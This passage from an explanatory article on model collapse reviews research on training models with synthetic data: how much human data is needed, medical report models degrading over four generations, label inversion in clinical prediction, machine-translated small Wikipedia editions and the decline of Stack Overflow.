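Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. Schaeffer and colleagues quote them as saying that collapse generally persists "as long as the fraction of training data which is synthetic does not vanish", so keeping the synthetic share constant at a low level would not prevent it.

Differences in set-up explain much of the disagreement. According to Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues study a single round of training in which some of the labels come from a source that differs from the real one. A simple average shows the effect. Suppose 1% of a firm's records give a notice period that is 30 days too long. The average over all the records is then 0.3 days too long, whether there are a thousand records or a billion. Adding more data with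 the same mixture reduces random error but doesn't change this one.

In the regression that Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied, the synthetic labels come from a model whose error shrinks as the number of examples grows, so more data per generation also improves the synthetic labels. Both results can be correct, and which one applies depends on whether the model's mistakes are mostly random sampling errors or a consistent bias, such as a preference for the most common wording. The size of the bias also matters, since an error of 0.3 days counts as collapse under a strict definition but might never affect a client.

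Barzilai and Shamir set out more general conditions under which accumulation works. They assume that the model can represent the true distribution and that a small change in its parameters changes its output only slightly. They also assume some technical conditions that they think neural networks mostly satisfy, at least approximately. Under these conditions, the model stays close to the true distribution with high probability, even as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of examples per generation has to grow only very slowly, in proportion to a power of the logarithm of the number of generations.

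Without such conditions, accumulation can fail by the second generation. One example starts with real numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The family of models can also put a little probability between 2 and 3, including a narrow spike at any point there. One parameter controls both this probability and the length of a gap just below 1.

The largest number in a sample of n will fall slightly short of 1, so the first model estimates a small gap. This barely affects its accuracy, but it gives the model a total probability of about 1/(4n) between 2 and 3. When the model generates n numbers, there is roughly one chance in five that at least one of them lands there. By raising the parameter, the second model can place a very narrow spike on that stray number and give it an enormous probability density. This moves a substantial part of the model's probability to a place where there was never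 any real data, even though all the real data is still in its training set.

Barzilai and Shamir call their examples artificial and doubt that anything similar could happen in models that respond smoothly to small changes. Still, the examples show that keeping the original data is no guarantee by itself, even when a model learns well from real data alone.

### How much human data is enough

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) groups the existing remedies into accumulating old data and regularly adding real data. Several papers from 2026 try to determine how much real data a developer needs for the second remedy. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that the models stay within a limited distance of a stable state once the ratio of human to synthetic data passes a threshold.

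*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reports an experiment in which each round added 5,000 images to a common pool. Some were new real images, and the current model generated the rest. The training program treated them all alike, with no attempt to detect which were generated. The experiment measured error by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better models. The first model's FID was 33.8.

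The error never fell below that figure when all the added images were generated. With 75% generated images, it fell below the figure and stayed there from the third round on. So the model kept the benefit of further training when only a quarter of the added images were real, even though nobody could tell which ones those were.

Knowing which images were real would still have been valuable, because keeping the generated images did more harm than discarding them would have. When a quarter of each addition was generated, the error stayed about 3 to 4 points above that of a model trained only on real images, whose error reached 9.7 after nine rounds. Discarding the generated images would have left 35,000 real ones and an error of 10.3.

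*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a limit on synthetic data for training AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The limit is the ratio of synthetic to real data at which success on new tasks, after peaking, falls 5% below the level reached by training on real data alone. For AutoPlay, one method of producing synthetic tasks, the limit was about 3.4 synthetic examples for each real one. Methods whose output drifted from the real data faster reached their limits sooner.

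Because of these differences, a single percentage is unlikely to suit every use. Xie and Hu advise no more than 10% synthetic data in medicine, law and finance. They would allow 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions, with extra weight on rare examples, and 60% to 90% for low-risk creative work. These figures are sensible starting points, but developers would have to test them on their own task, especially its rare cases.

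The kind of human contribution also matters. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) compared ways of allocating a fixed number of training examples in physics and mathematics. Adding a new real question generally helped more than adding another generated answer to an old one, because further answers to the same few questions soon stopped adding new information. With the same total number of examples, extra answers to the original questions did better than new questions that a model derived from them, although the derived questions had seemed to help at first.

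### What old data can do

In most of these experiments, human data helped just by remaining in the training set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no original stories after the first generation. Their "real" data was TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. The test was still valid because it measured how far the later models moved from the original collection.

The studies that did use fresh data drew it from an unchanging source. Alemohammad and colleagues added new handwritten digits of the same kind as the old ones. In the 2026 image experiment, all the real images came from a fixed training set of 45,000. Fresh examples helped because they showed the model more of the same distribution. Collecting all the data at the start and releasing it in instalments would have given the same result.

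The practical lesson is to keep human records and label them as human while they can still be told apart from model output. This is much cheaper than paying experts to produce more, but it won't be enough if the archive is too small to contain the rare cases. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading AI laboratories already hold large collections of human text. A hospital department or a small law firm may not have saved its own human-written records before it began working with a model.

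Shumailov and colleagues recommend preserving the original data and securing a continuing supply of text that no language model wrote. Their experiment supports the first recommendation but could not test the second. The ninth model was tested on the same Wikipedia articles as the first, so learning about later events would not have improved its score. Le's experiment was an exception among these experiments because the right answers changed. Its fictional people moved to new cities, and old statements about them became a source of error. Programmers face the same problem when the software they ask about changes but the archived answers are not updated.

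## Medical reporting models trained on machine-written records

Rare cases tend to disappear when models train on machine-written text, and in medicine those cases are often dangerous. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) retrained medical models for four generations on their predecessors' output. The models lost most of their medical vocabulary and stopped reporting serious findings on X-rays. However, no doctor corrected the text between generations, so the experiment's conditions were much harsher than those in hospital practice.

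### Four generations of notes

The researchers worked with four collections of text:

- 216,307 chest X-ray reports that radiologists at a Boston hospital wrote between 2011 and 2016;
- 790 clinical notes from several specialties;
- 1,000 records of glaucoma patients at a Beijing hospital;
- 9,464 sets of discharge instructions, each with the patient's diagnoses and medications.

For most of this text they used versions of GPT-2, the smallest of which is about the size of the model in the *Nature* experiment. For the glaucoma records they used Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The first model in each series was trained on the real records and then generated a synthetic collection of the same size. Each later model was trained only on the collection generated by the model before it.

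Every new model started from the same checkpoint, a general-purpose model saved before any medical training. If each generation had instead continued from the previous one, the decline might have come from training one model too many times. Here, only the text passed from one generation to the next, so the text must have caused the decline.

The reset also removes whatever an earlier model had learned from real records. A hospital that updates last year's model would keep some of that knowledge. In Le's test with fictional people, models that carried their learning forward named the right city far more often than models that restarted each round. The figures from He et al. may therefore overstate the loss for a hospital that updates its existing model.

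The vocabulary of the X-ray reports fell from 12,078 different words to about 200. In a sample of fourth-generation reports, masses, nodules and fractures did not appear. The 790 clinical notes contained 656 different medical terms, but the fourth synthetic collection contained 222. Over the same generations, perplexity on real notes rose from 17 to 787.

Giving the model information about the patient did not prevent the decline. The discharge instructions became longer, but phrases that told the patient to do something, such as take a medicine or come back for a check-up, fell from 7.9 to 1.2 per 1,000 words.

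In the glaucoma records, by contrast, vocabulary more than tripled, but many of the new words had nothing to do with medicine. Terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. A developer who tracked only the number of different words would have thought the model was improving.

Chance is unlikely to explain the losses in the largest collection, because a finding that occurs in one report in a thousand should appear about 216 times among 216,307 reports. The way the models generated text is a more likely cause. In several experiments, He and colleagues used settings that favour probable words, and in some they allowed only the 50 most likely tokens at each point, so a lower-ranked term could not appear there, however many reports the models generated.

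### Real X-rays with synthetic reports

Using 9,781 chest X-rays and R2GenGPT, a system that writes a report from an image, He and colleagues tested whether training on real X-rays keeps a model reporting real findings. Every generation trained on the same X-rays, but after the first generation, the previous model wrote the reports paired with them.

By the fourth generation of models, fewer than 1% of the reports were unique, compared with 96% at the start. Their vocabulary had shrunk from 8,186 words to 94. The models mentioned 80% of serious findings at first and 8% at the end. When one model's report leaves out fluid around the lung, the next model trains on an X-ray that shows the fluid and a report that doesn't mention it, so it learns to leave the fluid out too.

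For these reports the researchers used beam search, as Shumailov and colleagues had, and this probably made the decline steeper.

The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" when a serious finding was present, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. It isn't clear what these are percentages of. If they are percentages of X-rays with a serious finding, 40.3% is hard to reconcile with the result that about 95% of all fourth-generation reports called the X-ray normal. If they are percentages of all reports, the two results are consistent if about 42% of the X-rays showed a serious finding, in which case nearly every patient with such a finding received a normal report. The two measures may also define a normal report differently.

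The paper gives conflicting values for three other results:

| Result | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the overall safety score | 70% | 55% (from 0.843 to 0.381) |
| Detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) | from 82% to 30% | from 34.2% to 95.2% |
| Normal reports from the first model | 60% | 40.1% |

The safety score almost certainly fell by 55% rather than 70%. A third of the score depends on how rarely the model invents findings. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, which by itself contributes 0.26 to the score, while a 70% fall would leave only 0.25 in total.

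The rise in pneumothorax to 95.2% can hardly be real. If 95% of the reports had wrongly described a collapsed lung, the rate of invented findings would have risen sharply, and 95% of the reports could not also have been normal. To measure how many findings the models caught, He and colleagues used a keyword search that looked for a negation in the 30 characters before each finding. The search may have counted negated mentions of pneumothorax as detections, because in a list such as "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "no" is more than 30 characters before "pneumothorax". Radiologists often write such lists, so the fall from 82% to 30% is uncertain too.

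The two figures for normal reports add up to almost exactly 100%, so one of them is probably the share of abnormal reports. The paper describes the balance as having "inverted", which fits a starting share of 40.1% better. With either figure, normal reports became much more common even though the X-rays were the same.

### Confident on its own text

He and colleagues also found that the models kept getting better at predicting their own kind of text and worse at predicting real records. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 X-ray reports per generation, the fourth-generation model had a perplexity of 1.08 on synthetic reports and 211.5 on real ones. This means that the model typically gave the next token a probability of about 93% on synthetic reports and below 0.5% on real ones.

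Both numbers have the same cause. A model that writes nearly the same report every time can easily predict another copy of that report, but when a radiologist describes an old rib fracture, the model has to predict words that have almost vanished from its training data.

This could mislead a hospital that tests a model on recent records. If a machine drafted most of them, the model's score may improve while its performance on human-written notes declines. Testing the model on older human-written records kept out of training would reveal the problem. However, these figures measure the model's confidence about wording, not the probability it would assign to a diagnosis.

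### Adding real reports, more synthetic reports, or a filter

The researchers then tried to prevent the decline. They mixed real reports into each generation's training set, which always contained 5,000 reports in total. In another version they used only synthetic reports but increased their number each round. The first model, trained on real reports, had a perplexity of about 5.4, as calculated from the increases that the paper gives. The fourth generation did as follows:

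| Training data | Perplexity on real reports | Multiple of the first model's |
|---|---|---|
| All synthetic | 211.5 | 39 |
| All synthetic, rising to 25,000 reports | 346.6 | 64 |
| 25% real | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| 25% real, filtered | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| 50% real | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| 75% real | 6.2 | 1.1 |

The first quarter of real data made by far the biggest difference to perplexity, but it did not make the model's own reports more varied. The fourth generation used only 43 different words with 25% real data, compared with 62 with none. The first model had used thousands (the paper gives conflicting figures of 6,025 and 3,611). A model can evidently assign reasonable probabilities to unusual reports and still almost never write one, especially if its settings favour probable words. Developers therefore need to check what a model writes as well as how well it predicts.

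More synthetic data did not help. He and colleagues conclude that it made the decline worse, but perplexity in the comparison group varied so widely (mean 211.5, standard deviation 209) that the difference may be due to chance.

The filter kept the three-quarters of synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favored unusual real reports. This raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93, while perplexity hardly changed.

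Tests with a chest X-ray generator gave broadly similar results. When it was trained without real images, the share of generated images that appeared to show men rose from 53% to about 70% in four generations. Mixing in 50% real images brought the share back to 53%, but using more synthetic images did not. Filtering worked better here than for text. A filtered mixture with 25% real images came close to the image quality of an unfiltered mixture with 50%.

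He and colleagues suggest that at least 50% to 75% of the data may need to be real. Their threshold is less strict than Xie and Hu's advice to keep synthetic data to 10% in medicine, and neither figure is likely to suit every hospital. Every mixture contained 5,000 reports, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on 1,250 real reports alone would have worked better than adding synthetic ones. Mixing and filtering both require the developer to know which reports are real.

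### How much clinicians correct

Two physicians reviewed 100 discharge summaries for He and colleagues, one from each of four model generations for each of 25 patients. In this test, generation 1 is the model trained on real summaries. The physicians edited each summary until it was fit for use, without knowing which generation it came from. On average, they changed 56.8% of the text from generation 1, 65.4% from generation 2, and 87.6% from generations 3 and 4. They kept less than 22% of the text from generations 3 and 4.

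Both physicians noticed the faults and rewrote nearly everything. This suggests that human review can be relied on to filter out bad text, though He and colleagues argue the opposite from the same result. Hurried doctors may well miss more, but the test did not examine them.

Even the model trained on real summaries was much worse than the products hospitals now use. Many clinics have an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. In the University of California, Davis pilot described earlier, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in such drafts. They also rated the errors in 356 drafts and found that 5.3% of the drafts contained at least one error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Omissions were the most common error, affecting 18% of the drafts, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*.

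Clinicians can also edit drafts mainly by adding to them. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports that clinicians added a median of 50 words to drafts with a median length of 168 words, and deleted a median of zero.

These changes often concern the details that disappeared in He and colleagues' experiment. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits to 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of these edits, 40% concerned tests, procedures or orders, 27% medications and 26% diagnoses. For example, a clinician changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", a form that resists treatment. The study included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it does not show how often they leave a draft unchanged.

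Clinicians also put back uncertainty that AI drafts leave out. One of the 30 people interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) complained of having said "possibly", only for the draft to present the diagnosis as definite. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced part of a draft, they added cautious wording more often than they removed it.

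A rough calculation shows why such edits matter more than their length suggests. In the experiment with 790 notes, each synthetic collection had on average about 76% as many medical terms as the one before. Suppose that clinicians' edits put any given term into the next training set with probability φ, and that otherwise it survives with a probability of 76%. By Le's formula, with no change in the outside world, the share of terms that remain settles at

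φ / (1 − (1 − φ) × 0.76).

About 81% of the terms remain if φ is 0.5, and about 32% if φ is 0.1. Without edits, all of them eventually disappear. Their survival depends on whether clinicians add the rare term when it applies to a patient, and a single word may be enough.

It is uncertain how reliably clinicians correct these drafts, and the amount of editing varies greatly between them. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identified 28 heavy editors, 13.5% of the total, who seem to have restructured whole drafts. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes from three commercial scribes and confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of them. Many failures concerned allergies or medications, and some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination that could not have taken place. The rate ranged from 28% to 97%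 depending on what counted as a failure.

None of these editing studies trained a new model on the corrected notes. Their results suggest that a collapse as fast as the one in He and colleagues' experiment is unlikely, but a slower loss is still possible, particularly where clinicians sign drafts without reading them closely. The edits can also cause problems. Jeong and colleagues found that when clinicians add details from outside the conversation, a model trained on those details may learn to make up similar ones.

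### When a correct prediction spoils the data

Some hospital models predict what will happen to a patient instead of writing reports. These models can affect later training data even if clinicians write every word of the record.

Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same dangerous pattern of test results, and 60 of them would die with the usual care. A model flags these patients, and the staff watch them more closely and save 20 of the 60. The hospital's records now accurately show 40 deaths among 100 patients with this pattern. A new model trained on those records estimates the risk at 40%, although it is still 60% with the usual care. If the staff then watch such patients less closely, more of them may die.

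In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022; published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues call this a label inversion, because the recorded outcome is the opposite of what the model predicted. They simulated it with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. In one simulation, they divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death, changed some deaths in the next period to survivals as if staff had acted on the model's warnings, and retrained it on the altered data.

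The researchers set each model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it correctly gave no warning. In the mildest case, one correct warning in 20 saved a patient. After one retraining, specificity was 0.27, compared with 0.44 for a model whose warnings had changed nothing. Among 1,000 survivors, that is 730 false alarms instead of 560. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds of retraining. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the published range of specificity lost after one retraining as 9% to 39%.

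Part of this drop may come from another assumption. In these simulations, staff neglected some patients whom the model had correctly rated as low-risk, and 1% of that group died as a result. A model that must still catch 90% of deaths has to flag many patients who look healthy. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining does harm even without neglect, but the exact numbers would probably differ in a real hospital.

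One model can also spoil the data used to train a different one. In a second simulation, doctors used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, and preventing the injury also saved some patients' lives. A new model trained on these records to predict death had a specificity of 0.58 instead of 0.63 when one in 20 correct kidney warnings worked, and 0.54 when half of them worked.

More expert practice would not solve this problem, because when experts succeed, the record no longer shows what would have happened without the warning. Vaid and colleagues tried leaving out patients whose care a prediction had changed, and also tried marking them for the model, but both methods only partly helped. Leaving patients out also removes many of the sickest, whom the model most needs to learn about. Models that diagnose a present condition do not have this difficulty, since later treatment can't change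 what an X-ray has already shown.

### Labelling machine-written entries

He and colleagues recommend that hospitals permanently tag AI-generated text, require a minimum share of human-written records for retraining, and have a clinician approve any document that goes to a patient. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025), in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, similarly recommend that developers label synthetic tabular patient data and keep adding real data during training.

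*Clinical Model Autophagy* (Shih, 2026) makes the most detailed of these proposals. The record system would automatically attach a tamper-evident mark to every entry that AI helped to write, so clinicians would have no extra work. Hospitals would also keep "Human Vaults", separate stores of documents such as pathology reports and discharge summaries that doctors completed without generative AI. Developers would use these documents to train and check later models.

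Shih acknowledges that the danger to hospitals is speculative and lists several drawbacks of guarding against it. Old record systems would need expensive changes, and strict filtering would leave less data for training. Human records contain old prejudices, which a vault could preserve. Doctors might also approve documents for the vault without reading them properly.

A simple label for AI-assisted entries would also not distinguish a draft that a doctor rewrote almost completely from one that nobody changed. If developers excluded both, they would lose the corrections along with the machine's text. Hospitals could avoid this by storing each draft with the signed note, so that developers could see exactly what the clinician changed. The studies at Irvine used such pairs, so at least some hospitals can already collect them.

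The label would also have to cover more than who wrote the note. If a model's warning changes a patient's treatment, the recorded outcome can skew the next model's predictions even when a doctor writes the note by hand. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* therefore urges health systems to track which patients' care was affected by a prediction.

Labels can preserve the value of records people have already written, but a vault of such records needs new ones to stay current. Some clinicians would have to keep writing notes without a draft from the scribe, perhaps for a small random sample of visits. They would lose part of the time the scribe was meant to save.

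## Wikipedia editions filled by machine translation

Clinicians who edit an AI scribe's draft know what happened during the visit and what the note should contain. Small editions of Wikipedia may have nobody with the knowledge to correct a machine-translated article. On 12 September 2025, the committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions agreed to close the Greenlandic edition, where machine translation had frequently produced nonsense.

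Some commentators fear a downward spiral in which translation systems trained on bad translations produce even worse ones. There is good evidence that some Wikipedia editions contain bad translations, but much less evidence that this spiral is happening.

### A watermark for machine translations

Translation systems learn from documents that exist in two languages. Developers find these by searching the web for pages that seem to be translations of each other, usually without knowing who or what translated them. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (2011), Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues warned that a system trained this way could learn from its own earlier output and reinforce its mistakes. Four of the five researchers worked at Google, which already offered free translation online.

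To estimate the size of the problem, they searched the source code of web pages for plug-ins that translate a site automatically. Among documents paired with English ones, pages with these plug-ins supplied 50.6% of the Tagalog material, 44.5% of the Hindi and 41.9% of the Galician, the three highest shares. These figures cover only paired documents, not everything online in those languages. However, the search missed any machine translation that people had pasted in by hand.

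Their remedy was to mark the system's output so that its developers could recognize it later and leave it out of training. A sentence usually has several acceptable translations. The system produced 100 candidates for each sentence, and a secret formula (a hash function) turned each candidate into a string of ones and zeros. For ordinary text, about half the digits are ones. The system favoured good translations whose strings had more ones than usual. A statistical test on a whole document could detect the extra ones, though a reader wouldn't notice any difference.

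If an unmarked document yields 1,000 digits, for example, about 500 should be ones. Fewer than one in a thousand such documents would have 550 or more.

Changing one word of a sentence changes its whole string, so the researchers also tried applying the formula to runs of three to five words. An edit then affects only the runs that contain the changed word. For French, the test detected 77% of marked text with this method, down from 85%, with the same small loss in translation quality. Across several languages, they report detecting over 80% of marked text while wrongly flagging 5% to 8% of other text.

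Suppose that Google's system translated 50 of 100 equally long Tagalog documents and humans wrote the other 50. A filter that catches 80% of the machine translations and wrongly discards 5% of the human-written documents would leave 10 machine translations and about 47 human-written documents. The share of machine translations would fall from 50% to about 17%.

That would be a large improvement, but the filter recognizes only translations from whoever holds the secret formula, and several companies and free tools were already producing them. It would also discard a translation that a fluent speaker had lightly corrected, because the mark is meant to survive small edits.

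### Why developers rely on small editions

A few bad Wikipedia articles hardly affect a model of English, because it learns from so much other text. But for languages such as Cherokee and Cree, Wikipedia is one of the few public collections of text. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers have used Wikipedia to train multilingual models and to build software that sorts web pages by language. If that software learned a language from bad articles, it may also fail to recognize good text in that language elsewhere on the web.

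Developers also tend to treat Wikipedia as an example of good writing. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that training sets typically include high-quality sources such as Wikipedia several times. This repeats any mistakes in the articles too.

Tatariya and colleagues tested every Wikipedia edition except the English one with filters that developers normally use on messy web pages. The filters removed text in the wrong script and articles that were identical or nearly identical to others, eliminating 29% of the articles and 12% of the text. The check for exact copies alone removed almost 60% of the Yoruba edition's articles, and many of those contained only the word *Ìtokasí* ("reference"). The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, had 6.1 million articles, but 80% were near-duplicates, largely because bots had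 written them from templates.

Script filtering can detect untranslated text, such as the Assamese article on Alexander Fleming, which is mostly copied directly from the English one. It misses bad translations written in the right alphabet. Tatariya and colleagues say these are hard to detect without human evaluation, which requires people who know the language.

### The Greenlandic edition

In Eurac Research's *Greenland*, minority rights researcher Mattia Zeba summarizes a September 2025 MIT Technology Review report on the Greenlandic Wikipedia. People who did not speak Greenlandic had filled much of the edition using machine translation. The articles contained grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd factual claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who couldn't read it.

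The committee's decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, supports the main points of this account. A committee member signing as MF-W wrote that most articles were short or unintelligible. The machine-translated text had come first from experimental Greenlandic translation software and more recently from tools such as Google Translate. The only active administrator, presumably Wehr, had academic expertise in Greenlandic and had to keep finding and deleting this text.

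Machine translation was only one of the reasons for closing the Greenlandic edition. According to MF-W, just one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, although the language has roughly 60,000 speakers. The edition had hardly grown in five years, and people in Greenland seemed to have a negative attitude towards it. It had never had a viable community of writers for AI to drive away, and translation software made it easy for outsiders to supply the articles instead.

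The language of teaching in Greenland may partly explain the shortage of writers. Zeba notes that upper secondary schools teach mainly in Danish, and that the University of Greenland mostly uses Danish and English because it lacks Greenlandic materials and qualified lecturers. Many of the people best able to write an encyclopedia article on chemistry or law have therefore studied the subject in another language.

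The committee decided to move any remaining articles to the Incubator, a Wikimedia site for trial editions, where speakers could resume work on them. This preserves whatever is worth saving and keeps the edition from looking like a finished reference work. It does not change the copies that developers have already made, which may still include articles the administrator later deleted.

### Sentences in eight languages at once

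Wikipedia is only a small part of the web, and Thompson and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, looked for machine translation on a much larger scale. They started with ccMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs from a public archive of web pages. Software had matched sentences with similar meanings across languages. Thompson and colleagues then merged pairs that shared a sentence. If "hello" was paired with the Spanish "hola" and also with the Portuguese "olá", all three became one group. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

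Researchers suspected that sentences available in many languages were mostly machine-translated, and tested this by using a program to estimate translation quality. Translations of sentences available in two languages scored 74.5 on average, while those of sentences available in eight or more scored 68.3. The score fell in all eight translation directions they tested.

Sentences with versions in three or more languages made up 57.1% of the collection. The collection contains only sentences that have at least one translation, so this figure is not the share of the web that machines translated. A translation existed for 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French sentences in the web pages the collection came from, and some of those sentences were the originals.

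The problem appears to be worse in languages with less text online. In the ten smallest languages in the collection, the average sentence and its translations spanned 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten largest. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web content in the smaller languages.

This is probably right, but it is an inference. They measured translation quality only between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, and they could not calculate the share of translated text for the 36 smallest languages. Some independent support comes from the makers of Paracrawl, another collection. When they used simple rules to filter out the output of common translation plug-ins, they lost most of the paired text they had gathered in smaller languages that popular translation systems cover.

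The web pages date from December 2017 to February 2020, before ChatGPT, so the figures describe an earlier web and older translation systems. They also don't apply to languages those systems didn't yet support.

The study also found a problem with what gets translated, which even a perfect translator would not have solved. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences available in two languages and 40.1% of those available in eight or more. Many in the second group came from articles that took little effort to write, such as one giving six tips for new boat owners. The researchers suspect that publishers translate such articles in bulk to earn advertising money. A small language may therefore have many of these articles online but very little about its own region's history or law.

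### Do later models get worse?

Zeba writes for Eurac Research that poor translations of Greenlandic enter training data and make later translations unreliable, a cycle he calls a "doom loop". His fear is reasonable, given what happens when language models are repeatedly retrained on their own text, but he does not measure the effect. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) says the effects of model collapse on language are underexplored, and notes that small losses can build up unnoticed in text, whereas faults in generated images are visible.

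A single step of the loop is easier to test. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) trained small language models on English text that Google's Gemma 3 had translated from 24 other languages, and compared them with models trained on the same amount of text originally written in English. The training sets held up to a gigabyte of text.

On ordinary English web pages, the model trained on a gigabyte of original English had a perplexity of 15.3. The best model trained on translations, which used Swedish web pages, scored 21.0, and the one that used Ukrainian pages scored 26.0. Part of this gap arises because the original English came from the same collection as the test pages. The gap was smaller on travel guides, where original English scored 15.6 and the best translated set, from Maltese, scored 16.9. No translated set matched original English on any of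 the four kinds of text tested.

The effect on grammar was less consistent. Kunz gave the models pairs of sentences, one correct and one with an error, and counted how often they assigned the correct one a higher probability. With a gigabyte of text, the model trained on original English scored 75.4%, compared with 74.4% for the model trained on translations from Swedish and 70.9% for the one trained on translations from Arabic. With a tenth as much text, the original-English model scored 67.1%, and three of the models trained on translations scored slightly higher.

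Better translations generally produced better models. In the smaller training sets, the correlation between a standard score of translation quality and the model's perplexity (where lower is better) was −0.83. Because translating into English is easier than translating into a small language, Kunz regards her results as the best that such training is likely to achieve. A Greenlandic model trained on machine translations would probably do worse than hers.

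Still, this experiment compared translated text with an equal amount of original text, which small languages usually don't have. Kunz cites research in which adding text translated from English improved models of Indian languages. So translated text can be worse for training than original text and still be better than nothing. But it has to be good enough for a model to learn something true about the language, and most of the Greenlandic articles probably weren't.

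Tatariya and colleagues ran the closest test on Wikipedia itself, training models on the editions before and after filtering. Models trained on the filtered text mostly did as well or better, and the gains were largest for the poorest editions. This suggests that bad articles can measurably harm models, or at least that developers lose little by discarding them. But the filters mainly removed duplicates and text in the wrong script, so the result is weak evidence about how much harm mistranslations do.

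Recent improvements in Greenlandic machine translation are also evidence against a simple downward spiral. In *As AI makes Arctic languages accessible, fears of disinformation rise* (Ellekrog, 2024), the media researcher Signe Ravn-Højgaard says that within a few months, models such as ChatGPT became able to produce high-quality translations of Greenlandic texts. They improved while the Greenlandic Wikipedia was still full of bad articles.

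This is one researcher's impression, and it seems to conflict with MF-W's complaint nine months later that AI tools often produced nonsense. The two may have been thinking of different tools or directions of translation. Translating Greenlandic into Danish or English is probably easier than writing good Greenlandic, although Ravn-Højgaard also feared that foreign scammers could now write to Greenlanders in their own language. Her account at least suggests that bad Wikipedia articles did not prevent models from improving.

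### Small editions in better condition

A language with little text online can still have a clean Wikipedia. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers according to how much their filters removed from each. The best tier included 113 editions in languages with very little data for training models. The researchers take this as a sign that dedicated communities look after those editions.

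That is plausible, but the ranking isn't enough to confirm it. An edition full of varied machine translations in the right script would also pass the filters, and a small edition that nobody has tried to expand might pass too. Fluent readers would have to check a sample of articles from each edition to find out.

Editors of the English Wikipedia have set stricter rules on AI. Since August 2025 they have been able to nominate articles for rapid deletion if they suspect that a language model wrote them. In March 2026 they banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own text or translate articles from other editions. Such rules work only if enough editors can recognize a bad article, and the Greenlandic edition relied on a single administrator to do this.

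Greenlanders write in their own language online, but mostly outside Wikipedia. About 80% of the population uses Facebook, according to Ellekrog. Ravn-Højgaard's team studied Facebook pages and groups whose main language was Greenlandic, and their data included 27,596 posts and 197,679 comments. Developers would need permission to train on such text, and everyday conversation is a poor guide to writing an encyclopedia. But they could compare a model's Greenlandic with it, and some of the people who wrote it could judge whether a translation makes sense.

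## Stack Overflow after programmers stopped asking in public

Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, once had a great many contributors, unlike the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Programmers asked about 207,000 questions there in March 2014 and fewer than 1,000 in September 2026. Developers of language models had trained them on the site's answers, and many programmers now ask those models instead. The old answers are still online, but software keeps changing, and far fewer people now explain in public how to deal with the changes.

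### How a stranger's problem became training data

Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky, two programmers with popular blogs, opened Stack Overflow in 2008. According to the essay *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, a search for an error message in those days often led to a site that charged $20 a month to see answers other programmers had written for free. Free forums listed replies chronologically, so the one that worked might be on the fifth page. On Stack Overflow, readers voted on answers, and those with the most votes moved to the top. Readers also left comments, such as warnings that a solution no longer worked in a newer version.

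Each page therefore gave a model a pair to learn from, often a more complete one than in the invented law firm's files. The question usually contained the code that had failed, the answer explained why it failed, and the votes showed what other programmers thought of the answer. Votes are an imperfect verifier because an answer that was right in 2012 keeps its votes after it goes out of date, but the date and comments help readers notice when this has happened.

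The answers were also free to reuse, since contributors publish them under Creative Commons licences, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that data from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, was a core component of the training data for Meta's LLaMA and for models trained on The Pile, a public text collection. OpenAI signed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024.

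### Counting the questions

The site's Data Explorer lets anyone query its database. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts of new questions from the database as it stood on 24 October 2026:

| Month | New questions |
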